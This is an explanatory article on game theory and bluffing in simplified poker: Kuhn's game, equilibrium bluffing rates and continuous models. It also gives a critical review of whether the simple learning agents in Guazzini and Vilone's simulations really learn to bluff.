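# Does bluffing emerge from simple learning rules in repeated poker-like games?

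## What is a bluff, and what would count as learning to bluff?

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards their opponents cannot see. A player can win the money on the table by showing the best hand, or by betting until everyone else gives up, in which case nobody compares cards. Bluffing means betting with a weak hand in the hope that the others give up.

The mathematicians Émile Borel and John von Neumann both analysed bluffing in simplified poker games in the first half of the twentieth century. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn reduced the pack to three cards, worked out every optimal way to play, and found that optimal play can include bluffing. This work belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and it concerns players who calculate perfectly. Whether players who calculate nothing would also end up bluffing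 is a separate question. Suppose an agent, here a very small computer program, is told nothing about bluffing and keeps a probability for each action, which it raises after winning chips and lowers after losing them. Guazzini and Vilone simulated agents of this kind in *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) and reported that they learn to bluff and that the best bluffer usually wins. To judge that result, a reader needs the rules of a small poker game, a few terms from game theory and a definition of a bluff.

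### A hand of three-card poker

*Bluffing and exploitation* (Billingham, 2013) describes one of the smallest games that can still be called poker. The deck has only an ace, a king and a queen, ranked from high to low. Two players, Tom and John, must each put one chip, the ante, on the table before seeing any cards. The chips on the table are called the pot. Each player then receives one card and looks at it privately.

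Say Tom gets the queen, the worst card in the pack, and John gets the king. Tom acts first. He can check, which means adding nothing, or bet one more chip. If he checks, both players turn over their cards, which is called the showdown, and Tom loses his ante. If he bets and John calls, John matches the chip and Tom loses two chips at the showdown. If John folds instead, he gives up his ante, and Tom takes the pot without showing his card, finishing one chip ahead.

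Most of the choices in this game are obvious. Tom bets the ace, hoping that John calls, which is known as a value bet. John calls a bet with the ace and folds the queen, so Tom checks the king, because John would fold the worse card and call only with the better one. The two open decisions are whether Tom bets the queen, which would be a bluff, and whether John calls with the king, which wins only if Tom is bluffing.

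In Kuhn's own game, the second player may also bet after the first player checks, and the first must then call or fold. There are five possible betting sequences.

| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | higher card wins 1 chip |
| checks | bets | folds | second player wins 1 |
| checks | bets | calls | higher card wins 2 |
| bets | folds | | first player wins 1 |
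| bets | calls | | higher card wins 2 |

Researchers who want a game closer to real poker often use Leduc Hold'em, as *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) does. The six-card deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. After a first round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round follows at double the stakes. Players may also raise, which means answering a bet with a bigger one.

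### The terms from game theory

All of these two-player games are zero-sum, so whatever Tom wins, John loses. Unlike chess, they also involve hidden information. When John holds the king, he cannot tell whether Tom is betting with the ace or the queen. A strategy is a complete plan for the game. Parsons, Tingley and Zajdela (2021), in *When to Hold ’Em*, compare it to a computer program that a player writes in advance, with an instruction for every hand. "Bet the ace, check the king and the queen" is a strategy for Tom. A mixed strategy leaves some instructions to chance, such as "bet the queen with probability one third".

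A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. If Tom never bets his queen, his bets always mean he has the ace, so John's best response is to fold every king. If Tom always bets his queen, John's king faces the ace and the queen equally often. Calling then wins two chips half the time and loses two the other half, for an average of zero, while folding always loses one, so John should call with every king. But once John does that, Tom does better to stop bluffing, after which John should go back to folding, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

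The players stop adjusting to each other at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only his own. In this game, the equilibrium requires mixed strategies. Tom bets the queen one time in three, and John calls with the king one time in three. Tom then wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, which is the value of the game to him.

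Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. Caen and colleagues define it as what a best-responding opponent wins against the strategy, minus what the same opponent would win at equilibrium. The following table lists Tom's result on each of the six equally likely deals when he never bluffs and when he always bluffs, with John playing his best response in each case. The table is not in Billingham's text but follows from his rules.

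| Tom's card | John's card | Tom never bets the queen, John folds the king | Tom always bets the queen, John calls with the king |
|---|---|---|---|
| ace | king | +1 | +2 |
| ace | queen | +1 | +1 |
| king | ace | −1 | −1 |
| king | queen | +1 | +1 |
| queen | ace | −1 | −2 |
| queen | king | −1 | −2 |
| Average | | 0 | −1/6 |

Tom could have had 1/18 per hand, so never bluffing has an exploitability of 1/18 − 0 = 1/18. Always bluffing has an exploitability of 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9, which is four times as large in this game.

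An agent can arrive at a strategy through a learning rule, a formula that changes the agent's action probabilities after each hand. In the two-player simulations of Guazzini and Vilone, an agent stores, for each card, a probability *P* of putting in its extra chip. After a win with that card, *P* becomes *P* + μ(1 − *P*), and after a loss it becomes μ*P*, where μ, the learning factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The rule does not represent the opponent or deception. With μ at 0.5, an agent that puts in the chip 40% of the time with a given card moves to 70% after one win with it and to 20% after one loss.

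### What makes a bet a bluff

Writers on poker define bluffing slightly differently. Kuhn defines it by the card alone. In a game with cards numbered 1 to 3, "bluffing means betting with a 1". Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, call a bet a bluff when the player knows it will lose if called, assuming the opponent plays well. Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, define a bluff as misrepresenting one's cards to make opponents fold.

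For simple agents, a workable definition of a bluff is a bet or raise with a hand that would probably lose a showdown. Such a bet profits mainly when the opponent folds. Its "purpose" in this sense depends on payoffs. Tom's bet with the queen can gain only if his opponent folds, whatever Tom has in mind, and even if a table of probabilities makes the bet for him. If the definition required an intention to deceive, agents like those of Guazzini and Vilone could never bluff, however they played, and there would be nothing to investigate. Bluffs are easy to identify in one-card games because no later card can improve a hand. In fuller forms of poker, a weak hand may still improve, so many bets are part bluff and part gamble on the next card.

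The definition also explains why the best hands for bluffing depend on what happens to a player who does not bet. Ferguson and Ferguson compare two models that differ only in this rule. In von Neumann's model, a player who does not bet goes to a showdown, and he should bluff with his worst hands. A middling hand can win some showdowns without a bet, so bluffing with it gives up that chance, while a hopeless hand has nothing to lose. In Borel's model, a player who does not bet must fold, so middling and hopeless hands are worth equally little unless he bets them. He does slightly better to bluff with the best of the hands he would otherwise fold, because the opponent may call with something even worse.

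A bluff also normally requires the players to act in turn. Tom bets, and John sees the bet before choosing whether to call or fold. The bet can change John's mind because Tom might be betting with the ace. If both players had to decide at the same time, Tom's queen would still win whenever John folded, but John would be deciding based on his own card alone. Guazzini and Vilone's two-player game uses simultaneous decisions of this kind. Von Neumann and his co-author Oskar Morgenstern also studied games with simultaneous bets. Over many hands, an agent that keeps betting with poor cards may still change how often its opponent folds. But its bet cannot influence the opponent's decision within the same hand, so this is bluffing in a weaker sense.

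### Psychology or odds

People who play little poker tend to think of bluffing as a contest of nerve and face-reading. Kuhn opened his paper by noting that poker's psychological side supposedly put it beyond mathematical analysis. Hurwitz and Marwala describe one school that considers bluffing purely psychological and another, which they side with, that considers it a purely statistical act, as sensible as any other play.

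The best argument for the statistical view comes from Parsons and colleagues, who remove psychology from the game. In their dice poker, each player secretly rolls a die and the higher number wins. The first player may bet or check. The second is a computer that plays perfectly and is given the first player's strategy, but not the roll. If the first player bets only on 4, 5 and 6, as caution suggests, the computer folds everything below 5, and the first player loses an average of 1/36 of a dollar per hand. Betting only on 5 and 6, or only on 6, breaks even, as does never betting. But betting on 1, 5 and 6 wins an average of 2/36 of a dollar per hand. The bluff with the 1 makes money even though the computer can't be rattled or misled about the strategy, because to catch the bluff it has to call more often, and so loses more to 5s and 6s.

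Designers of poker programs talk about bluffing the same way. Hernandez (2019), in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, quotes Noam Brown, a co-creator of the program Pluribus, as saying that bluffing is "really about math", not about looking into the other person's eyes, as is commonly believed. In one hand Hernandez describes, Pluribus bet all its chips with what was most likely a losing ace, and a professional folded a hand that would have won.

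Bluffing can be profitable even when players don't get tired, scared or angry, so it is reasonable to look for bluffs in agents that respond only to chips. Psychology may still matter among people, who do feel these things at the table.

### Three tests for the claim that bluffing emerges

"The agents learned to bluff" can mean several things, and some are much easier to satisfy than others.

The weakest test of bluffing, the presence test, is whether the agents bet weak hands at all. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between betting and checking bets the queen half the time, so it passes from the first hand, before it has learned anything. Simulations usually start with similarly random play. Guazzini and Vilone started their four-player agents with a probability of one third for every action and their two-player agents with random probabilities. When the two-player agents still sometimes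 played the lowest card at the end, they called it "the most explicit evidence of the emergence of bluffing". But a probability above zero may be left over from the start. A rule that cuts a probability by a fixed fraction after each loss makes it very small but never zero.

A persistence test checks whether weak-hand betting survives or grows over many hands, or dies out. The betting rate should settle well above zero, but it need not grow. In the three-card game, if Tom started by tossing a coin and learned to play perfectly, he would go from betting his queen half the time to betting it a third of the time, and stay there. Even if the rate does settle above zero, the cause may be the learning rule's formula instead of the game, and one way to find out is to change the opponent. Against a John who never folds, betting the queen loses two chips every time and checking it loses only one.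 A learning rule that keeps betting queens against him is not tracking what the bets earn.

The most demanding test concerns payoff, and it has a milder and a stricter version. In the milder version, bluffing must earn more than not bluffing against the opponents the agent actually meets. Tom's queen loses one chip if he checks. If John calls a fraction *q* of the time, a bet earns (1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 1 − 3*q* on average, which beats −1 as long as *q* is below two thirds. A bluff can therefore be the right choice even if it loses chips on average. In the stricter version, the rate of bluffing must be close to equilibrium, so that no opponent could take advantage of it. An agent can pass the milder test and fail the stricter one. If John folds every king and calls only with the ace, *q* is one half, and Tom does better by betting every queen than by checking. But that habit has an exploitability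 of 2/9, and John could take advantage of it by adjusting his play. An agent that passes only the milder test has adapted to its opponents, which is a real form of learning, but it has not found an equilibrium strategy.

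## How much bluffing does equilibrium play require?

The stricter payoff test compares an agent's bluffing rate with the equilibrium rate, so it needs a game whose equilibrium is known. That rate varies a good deal from game to game, depending on the size of the bet, how often players are dealt strong cards, and what the opponent is allowed to do after a check.

### The high-low game

In the easiest game to solve, only one player's card is hidden. Players A and B each ante one chip. A draws High or Low with equal chance and looks at it privately. B always holds a middle card, which beats Low and loses to High, and both players know this. A can check or bet one chip. If A checks, the better card wins the antes. If A bets, B can fold or call. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* solves this game, under the name Basic Endgame, for any ante, any bet and any chance of a winning card.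 Below, "the high-low game" means the version with one-chip stakes and equal chances.

A should always bet with High, because checking wins one chip and betting wins one or two. The remaining unknowns are the probability *x* that A bets with Low and the probability *q* that B calls.

When A holds Low, checking loses one chip and betting earns 1 − 3*q* on average, as with Tom's queen. The two actions earn the same when 1 − 3*q* = −1, so *q* = 2/3.

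After A bets, B can call or fold. A bets *x* Lows for every High. If B always calls, B loses two chips to the High and wins two from each Low, for a total of 2*x* − 2. If B always folds, B loses one chip each time, for a total of −(1 + *x*). The totals are equal when 2*x* − 2 = −1 − *x*, so *x* = 1/3.

At equilibrium, A bluffs with one Low in three, so one in four of A's bets is a bluff, and B calls two bets in three. With High, A wins 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 of a chip on average. With Low, A loses one chip on average, whether by checking or by bluffing. High and Low are equally likely, so A wins an average of (5/3 − 1)/2 = 1/3 of a chip per hand.

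If A never bluffed, B would fold to every bet, and A would win one chip with High, lose one with Low and break even on average. Bluffing therefore adds 1/3 of a chip per hand. All of that gain comes from the High cards, which earn an average of 5/3 chips instead of 1 because B now calls some of A's bets.

Both steps of the solution use what Ferguson and Ferguson call the indifference principle. When an opponent's optimal strategy mixes two actions, a player should choose probabilities that make those actions equally good for the opponent. A's bluffing rate and B's calling rate therefore each come from the other player's payoffs.

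The next table lists A's average result at four bluffing rates, calculated from the rules of the game. B's best response is whichever of the two replies leaves A with less.

| A bets Low | B always folds | B always calls | A's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 time in 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 time in 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| always | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

An agent that bluffs half the time with Low has an exploitability of only 1/12, so it is much closer to equilibrium than an agent that has learned never to bluff. A simulation that begins with random play therefore starts most of the way to equilibrium.

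### How the bet and the cards change the rate

The same two conditions give a rule for any stakes. Let *P* be the pot before the bet and *b* the size of the bet. A caller risks *b* chips to win *P* + *b*, the pot and the bet together. If there are *x* bluffs for each value bet, calling breaks even when *x*(*P* + *b*) = *b*:

bluffs per value bet = *b*/(*P* + *b*)

A player who bluffs risks *b* to win *P*. The bluff does exactly as well as giving up the pot when (1 − *q*)*P* = *qb*:

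calling rate = *P*/(*P* + *b*)

| Bet | Bluffs per value bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Calling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the pot | 1/5 | 1/6 | 4/5 |
| half the pot (high-low game) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| the pot | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| twice the pot | 2/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| ten times the pot | 10/11 | 10/21 | 1/11 |

Large bets go with more bluffing and less calling. However large the bet, bluffs never outnumber value bets in this game.

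The formula counts bluffs per value bet. How often a player should bluff with a losing card also depends on how common winning cards are. If a winning card comes with probability *w*, there are *w*/(1 − *w*) winning cards for each losing one, and the player should bet a losing card with probability *b*/(*P* + *b*) × *w*/(1 − *w*). Friedman (1971), in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, gives this rule for a bet of one unit. In his example, a player who seems to have the winning hand a quarter of the time, and who can bet the size of the pot, should bluff with 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of losing hands.

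McAdams's *Bluffing Game*, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps the high-low game's ratio of bet to ante but makes the good card rarer. Each player puts in $100, the bet is another $100, and A gets a good card only a third of the time. The handout leaves the solution to the students, but by the formula, A should bluff with 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the bad cards, half the rate of the high-low game, while B still calls two thirds of the time. A then loses about $11 per hand on average. Without any bluffs, B would fold to every raise and A would lose about $33, so A should bluff even though the game still loses A money.

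With the stakes of the high-low game, if A has a winning card at least three quarters of the time, A should bet every card and B should always fold. This is because calling loses B at least as much on average as folding, even if A bluffs with every losing card.

Situations like this occur at real tables. Ferguson and Ferguson describe a hand of five-card stud, a form of poker in which most cards lie face up. Player I shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Player II shows a pair of kings. Player I wins only if the one hidden card is a 4 or a 9, which completes a straight. Eight of the 44 cards not showing are 4s or 9s. If all 44 were equally likely, Player I should make a pot-sized bluff with 1/2 × 8/36 = 1/9 of the losing cards. But they point out that the true chance of Player I holding a winning card also depends on how both players bet in the earlier rounds, and that the two players would hardly ever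 agree on it.

They also report results, credited to an unpublished paper by Cutler, for a player who can choose the bet size. As long as winning cards are not too common, the player should always bet the maximum, with winning and losing cards alike. If the bet size varied with the card, the opponent could use it to learn about the card.

The limit of one bluff per value bet applies only in the last round of betting. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot-sized bet, and the winning card comes up no more than 4/9 of the time. Player I should start with 5/4 bluffs for each winning card, so most of the first bets are bluffs. If the opponent calls, Player I continues with only 2/5 of the bluffs. That leaves 5/4 × 2/5 = 1/2 of a bluff per value bet in the last round, which is the ratio given by the formula for a pot-sized bet. An observer who counted only first-round bets could easily mistake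 this for reckless play.

### Kuhn's game and its range of answers

In the high-low game, B has no private information. Kuhn's three-card game gives both players a private card and lets the second player bet after a check. Kuhn numbered the cards 1, 2 and 3, but here they are called jack, queen and king. When antes and bets are one chip, the second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, they always bet with the king and bet with the jack one time in three. After a bet, they always call with the king and call with the queen one time in three.

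Kuhn found that the first player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies, one for each value of a number α from 0 to 1/3. The first player bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α, but always checks the queen. If the opponent then bets against the queen, the first player calls with probability α + 1/3.

| Style of the first player | Bets the jack | Bets the king | Calls with the queen after checking |
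|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | never | never | 1/3 |
| α = 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| α = 1/3 | 1/3 | always | 2/3 |

With all of these strategies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thought this disadvantage plausibly came from having to act first, but the first player gains 1/18 in Billingham's game, which has the same cards and stakes. The only difference is that Kuhn's game lets the second player bet after a check.

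This right to bet also explains the range of bluffing rates. In the high-low game, checking High can never win more than one chip, so A bets it every time. In Kuhn's game the first player can check the king and hope that the second player bluffs with the jack. The payoffs at equilibrium come out equal:

- If the first player bets the king, the jack folds and the queen calls one time in three. The first player wins 1 against the jack and an average of 4/3 against the queen, or 7/6 overall.
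- If the first player checks the king, the jack bluffs one time in three and the queen checks. The first player wins an average of 4/3 against the jack and 1 against the queen, again 7/6 overall.

The first player can bet the king as often or as rarely as they like. They need only one bluff for every three value bets to keep the second player indifferent between calling and folding with a queen, the same proportion as in the high-low game. A first player who bets the king less often must also bluff less often, and one who always checks the king should never bluff with the jack. Perfect play for the first player can therefore include any bluffing rate from zero to one third. To judge whether an agent bluffs correctly here, an observer has to look at how it plays all three cards.

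Kuhn also showed that the range of equally good bluffing rates exists only when the bet equals the ante. If the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player always bets the king and has only one correct bluffing rate. If the bet is between one and two antes, the first player always checks the king and never bluffs, while the second player still bluffs.

In Kuhn's game, neither player needs to bluff when the bet is twice the ante. Bigger bets go with more bluffs in the high-low game, where B never holds a card that beats High. In Kuhn's game, however, a second player who bluffs with the jack after a check faces the king half the time. If the first player always checks and then folds the queen to a bet, the bluff wins the two antes in the pot half the time and loses a bet of two antes the other half, so it does no better than checking.

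### A continuous range of hands

A three-card deck has only one really bad card. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern analysed a game in which each hand is a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Both players ante one chip. The first player either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets a fixed amount. If the first player bets, the second player calls or folds.

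At equilibrium, the first player bluffs with hands below *u*, checks hands between *u* and *v*, and bets for value with hands above *v*. The second player calls with hands above *c*. When the bet is one chip, three conditions determine *u*, *v* and *c*.

1. The second player's hand at *c* must do equally well by calling and folding. Calling wins three chips from a bluff and loses one to a value bet, so 3*u* = 1 − *v*.
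2. The first player's hand at *v* must do equally well by betting and checking. A value bet there breaks even if half of the hands that call are worse, so *v* lies halfway between *c* and 1, and 2*v* = 1 + *c*.
3. The first player's hand at *u* must also do equally well by betting and checking. If the two antes count as belonging to nobody yet, a bluff wins 2 when the second player folds and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 2*c* − (1 − *c*). Checking wins the two chips with probability *u*. So 3*c* − 1 = 2*u*.

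The solution is *u* = 0.1, *c* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.7. The first player bluffs with the worst tenth of hands and bets the best three tenths for value, again one bluff for every three value bets, and gains an average of 1/10 of a chip per hand. If the rules set the bet at two chips, the first player bluffs with the worst ninth of hands and bets the best two ninths for value. That is one bluff for every two value bets, and the average gain rises to 1/9 of a chip. Ferguson and Ferguson note in their paper on this model that no other fixed bet earns the first player more.

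In this equilibrium, a player always takes the same action with a given hand. The player always bluffs with a hand of 0.05 and never with a hand of 0.15, so the randomness comes from the deal. With a finite deck, the required share of bluffs may not be a whole number of cards, and the player may have to bluff with some card only part of the time. *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) finds that bluffing is randomized in this way at some deck sizes but not at others.

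Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing. A player may want a weak hand to seem strong, so that the opponent folds, or strong hands to seem weaker, so that the opponent calls. Opponents call more readily if they know that some bets are bluffs. The one-chip game lets us measure both effects. The first player gains 0.1 of a chip per hand, whereas checking every hand would break even. The bluffs themselves contribute 0.01 of this gain, and value bets with strong hands contribute 0.09, but without the bluffs the second player would have no reason to call the value bets.

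### When the player can choose the bet

Real players usually choose how much to bet. *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy* (Norman, 2012) proves that von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium no longer exists when the first player can choose between two or more bet sizes.

Putting numbers into Norman's inequalities shows why. Suppose the players are at the equilibrium for two-chip bets, and the rules now also permit a one-chip bet. Let *p* be the rate at which the second player calls this smaller bet, and count the antes as belonging to nobody, as before. The worst hands earn 2/9 from their usual bluff. A one-chip bluff would earn them 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*, so the second player must call at least 16/27 of the time, or about 59%, to keep the first player from switching to the smaller bluff.

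The hand at 7/9, the weakest that bets for value, earns 14/9 by checking. If all the better hands call a one-chip bet and the remaining calls come from weaker hands, the bet earns 2(1 − *p*) + 3(*p* − 2/9) − 2/9 = 10/9 + *p*. To keep this hand from making the small bet, the second player must call at most 4/9 of the time, or about 44%. No calling rate satisfies both limits, so the first player always has some profitable use for the smaller bet.

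Norman's work is less clear about what replaces the old equilibrium. The mathematician Donald Newman had published a solution in 1959 for a game with no limit on bets. In it, the first player checks hands between 1/7 and 4/7. Hands above 4/7 bet more the stronger they are, and hands below 1/7 bluff, with the weakest betting the least. Each bet size comes from exactly one strong hand and one weak hand. For instance, the player bets two chips with a hand of either 25/28 or 1/14.

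Norman (2014) argued in *Sequential Rationality in Continuous No-Limit Poker* that this cannot be an equilibrium. He reasoned that if a bet could have come from either of two hands, each is equally likely, so half of all bets would be bluffs and the second player should call more. He proposed that the bettor should instead choose at random among several bets with each low hand, which would fit the common intuition that bluffing has a random element.

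But the two hands are not equally likely. The bet size changes faster from hand to hand among weak hands than among strong ones, so fewer weak hands bet close to any given amount. By Newman's formulas, the weak hands that bet between 1.9 and 2.1 chips span a range about 0.0054 wide, and the strong hands span about 0.0107. That makes one bluff for every two value bets, the ratio the bet-size formula requires for a pot-sized bet. The same calculation gives the right ratio at every bet size, so Newman's solution passes Norman's test.

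*Limit Continuous Poker* (Spears, 2026) reaches a compatible result for games with a minimum and maximum bet. It constructs an equilibrium in which each weak hand has one fixed bet size. Bet sizes vary within the weak hands and within the strong hands at rates that keep the two groups in balance.

Players can still bluff at random in these games. In Newman's solution, every hand below 1/7 loses to every hand that calls, so all of these hands earn the same average from any given bet. A player can swap bet sizes among them or assign the sizes at random without lowering the average payoff, provided that each bet size keeps the right share of bluffs. Norman is right that bluffing with a single bet size disappears and that random bluffing can replace it, but equilibrium play does not require random bluffing.

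### Why payoffs do not settle the bluffing rate

The indifference principle has an awkward consequence for an agent that learns only from chips. In the high-low game, what A earns with Low depends on how often B calls:

| B calls | Betting Low earns | Checking Low earns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 2 times in 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 times in 6 | −3/2 | −1 |

The table does not include A's own bluffing rate. If B calls two thirds of the time, A earns 1/3 of a chip per hand whether it bluffs with every Low, one Low in three, or none. A therefore gains nothing by moving towards the equilibrium rate or staying at it.

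The threat of a response holds the bluffing rate in place, as in the cycle between Tom and John. If A strays from one bluff in three, B gains by folding or calling more, which gives A a reason to turn back. These corrections work only if B notices and adjusts. Against an opponent who always calls two thirds of the time, A could drift to any bluffing rate without doing worse on average.

For the same reason, an observer can't infer an agent's bluffing rate from its average earnings. If the agent's bluffs and checks with Low earn the same on average, the opponent is calling at the equilibrium rate, but the agent could be bluffing at any rate.

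Bluffing is easier to learn in von Neumann and Morgenstern's game. With one-chip bets, only the hand at 0.1 earns the same from bluffing and checking. The worst hand earns 0.2 of a chip more by bluffing, so an agent has a clear reason to bluff with it against an equilibrium opponent. The advantage shrinks as hands improve, and at 0.09 it is only 0.02 of a chip. That is small compared with the result of a single bluff, which either wins one chip or loses two, so an agent would need a great many hands to find the boundary at 0.1.

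What the agent records also matters. At equilibrium in the high-low game, a bluff with Low fails two times in three, and a check fails every time. An agent that recorded only wins and losses would rate bluffing above checking, because its record would omit that a failed bluff loses twice as much as a check.

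## What did the agents do in the Guazzini and Vilone simulations?

Guazzini and Vilone simulated two games. In the first, four agents bet and raise, and an agent's probabilities change more when it wins or loses more chips. In the second, two agents decide at the same time whether to put in an extra chip, and each agent records only whether it won or lost, so losing two chips counts no more than winning one. The 2009 preprint contains both games, but their 2013 paper, *Bluffing as a Rational Strategy in a Simple Poker-Like Game Model*, includes only the two-player game.

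### The four-player game

Each player antes one chip and receives a random number between 0 and 1 as their hand. The first player, a different one each time, can stay in for free or raise by one chip. If nobody raises, the highest number wins the pot. After a raise, the other players can fold, call by matching the chip, or raise again by putting in two chips, which leads to another round of choices. If everyone else folds, the raiser takes the pot.

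An agent's strategy consists of three tables of probabilities, one each for folding, calling and raising. Each table has a cell for every combination of hand value and pot size, so one cell might hold the probability of raising with a weak hand when the pot is small. The three probabilities for each combination add up to 1 and all start at 1/3, so an untrained agent raises with its worst hands as often as with its best.

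After each hand, the agent adjusts the probability of the action it took:

new probability = old probability + μ × (chips won or lost) ÷ (chips held before the hand)

Suppose an agent with 1,000 chips and a learning factor μ of 0.5 raises once, and all three opponents call. If it wins, it gains six chips from their antes and calls, and the probability of raising in that cell increases by 0.5 × 6/1,000 = 0.003, from 0.333 to 0.336. If it loses the hand, it gives up two chips, and the probability falls by 0.001. At that rate, the agent would need about 56 wins in the same cell, with no losses, to go from raising a third of the time to half the time. Large pots change the probability far more, with a win of 150 chips adding 0.075 and a loss of 50 subtracting 0.025.

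Guazzini and Vilone did not apply the formula to folding. A player who folds always loses the chips already in the pot, so the formula would steadily lower the probability of folding. They changed that probability only when rescaling all three probabilities to add up to 1.

The formula makes an action more likely if it earns a profit, but a player who has already paid an ante needs to know whether the action does better than folding. A call that loses half a chip on average is better than a fold that loses the whole ante, yet the formula makes that call less likely.

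### Irregular tables as evidence of bluffing

Each simulation consisted of 20 games of 2,000 hands, and every agent began each game with 1,000 chips. When all four agents had a μ of 0.5, none of them dominated, and in a typical game their holdings stayed between about 700 and 1,400 chips. Over the 20 games, the average gain was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the starting capital.

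The four agents ended up with similar tables. They raised more often with high hands than with low ones, and more often when the pot was small. They had started out treating all hands alike, so they had learned something about hand strength just from winning and losing chips.

The evidence for bluffing is less direct. Guazzini and Vilone expected that with a medium-strength hand, the probability of raising would fall steadily as the pot grew, but they found jumps in every agent's tables. These "irregularities" made them think of bluffing. In their conclusions, they describe the expected pattern differently, as betting in proportion to both hand value and pot size, and again count departures from it as bluffs.

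A raise with a middling hand isn't necessarily a bluff, though, because the hand may well win the showdown. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's game, the player bluffs with the worst hands and checks the middling ones. Equilibrium play with four players could look different, but frequent raises with the worst hands would still be the clearest sign of bluffing. The preprint instead bases its argument on jumps in the middle of the table.

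The jumps could also come from cells that the agents seldom used. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) explains that small samples produce extreme results because the standard deviation of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. For example, the American counties with the lowest and highest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, since a single death in a county of 100 people can move the rate from one end of the scale to the other.

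The preprint does not give the number of cells in the tables or how often the agents used each one, but a rough calculation shows how thin the data could be. Suppose that each table has ten bands of hand values and ten bands of pot sizes, that an agent makes one decision per hand, and that each pot band comes up half as often as the one below it. (The preprint does report that larger raises became rarer at an exponential rate.) In 2,000 hands, an agent holds a hand from any given band about 200 times. If it raises a third of the time, it makes the following number of raises per game with hands from that band:

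| Pot band | Decisions per game | Raises per game | Raises in 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 100 | 33 | 667 |
| 3 | 25 | 8 | 167 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 42 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 2.6 |

The cells for large pots would therefore depend on a few raises, and each result changes the probability most in those cells. Averaging over 20 games reduces chance variation by a factor of about 4.5 but does not remove it.

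A cell that no agent ever uses stays at 1/3, even after averaging. If the probability of raising with a middling hand had fallen to 20% for moderately large pots, an unused cell for still larger pots would look like a sudden return to bold play. The same jump would appear in every agent's table and in every simulation. Guazzini and Vilone repeated their simulations to check the pattern and found "extraordinary coincidences" among the results. Recurring jumps are hard to explain by luck, but unused cells would produce them as readily as bluffing would. Counting how often the agents used each cell could distinguish the two explanations.

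### Groups with different learning factors

Guazzini and Vilone also varied μ. When all four agents had the same μ, their chip totals began to swing widely sooner at 0.9 than at 0.1. Agents with a μ of 0.5 made the largest raises and had the most daring strategies, meaning the strongest tendency to raise and bluff. Agents with a high μ played most conservatively.

In other simulations, three agents kept a μ of 0.5 and the fourth had a different value. The fourth agent's average gain increased with its μ. It lost chips when its μ was below 0.5 and won them when its μ was above 0.5.

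The preprint calls the game with one low-μ agent the "one-chicken" case. The name is misleading, since this agent tended to have the most daring strategy of the four and often lost the most. This may be because it had barely learned anything. With a μ of 0.1, the six-chip win described above would add only 0.0006 to a probability, so the agent would keep raising bad hands about a third of the time while the others became more selective. That can't be the whole explanation, because in games where all four agents had the same μ, they were most daring at 0.5.

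The three opponents of the low-μ agent learned to call raises often when the pot was large, even with fairly low hands. Guazzini and Vilone suggest that this "may be seen as another way of bluffing", but they also describe it as probably the best answer to an opponent who bluffs a lot. The second description is better because a call with a weak hand earns money if the raiser's hand is weaker still, whereas a bluff earns money if the opponent folds. An agent with a high μ playing against three agents with a μ of 0.5 was also very inclined to call, and it did well.

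### The two-player game

The second game has 25 cards, numbered 0 to 24. Each player antes one chip and draws a card. Both then choose at the same time whether to call, which here means putting in another chip, or to fold. This gives four possible results for player 1:

| | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 calls | higher card wins 2 | player 1 wins 1 |
| Player 1 folds | player 1 loses 1 | both take back their antes |

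Suppose player 1 draws the 5 and player 2 draws the 17. If both call, player 1 loses two chips. If only player 1 calls, player 1 wins one chip despite having the worse card. A call with the 0 can never win a showdown, so it is a bluff, though only in the weaker sense that applies to simultaneous decisions.

The agents follow the learning rule given earlier, which adjusts *P*, the probability of calling with a given card. A winning call raises *P* to *P* + μ(1 − *P*), whether it earns one chip or two, and a losing call lowers it to μ*P*. Folding leaves *P* unchanged, even when the opponent calls and the fold costs an ante.

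### Why μ is more than a learning speed

Guazzini and Vilone describe μ as both the speed of learning and a "risk propensity". In the four-player game it is a speed, because it multiplies gains and losses alike. In the two-player game, a win raises *P* by a fraction μ of its distance from 1, and a loss lowers *P* by a fraction 1 − μ of its value. With a μ of 0.7, a win therefore raises *P* by 70% of its distance from 1, while a loss lowers it by only 30%. With a μ of 0.3, these percentages are swapped. An agent with a μ of 0 ignores its wins and gives up a card after one loss, while an agent with a μ of 1 ignores its losses and always plays a card after one win.

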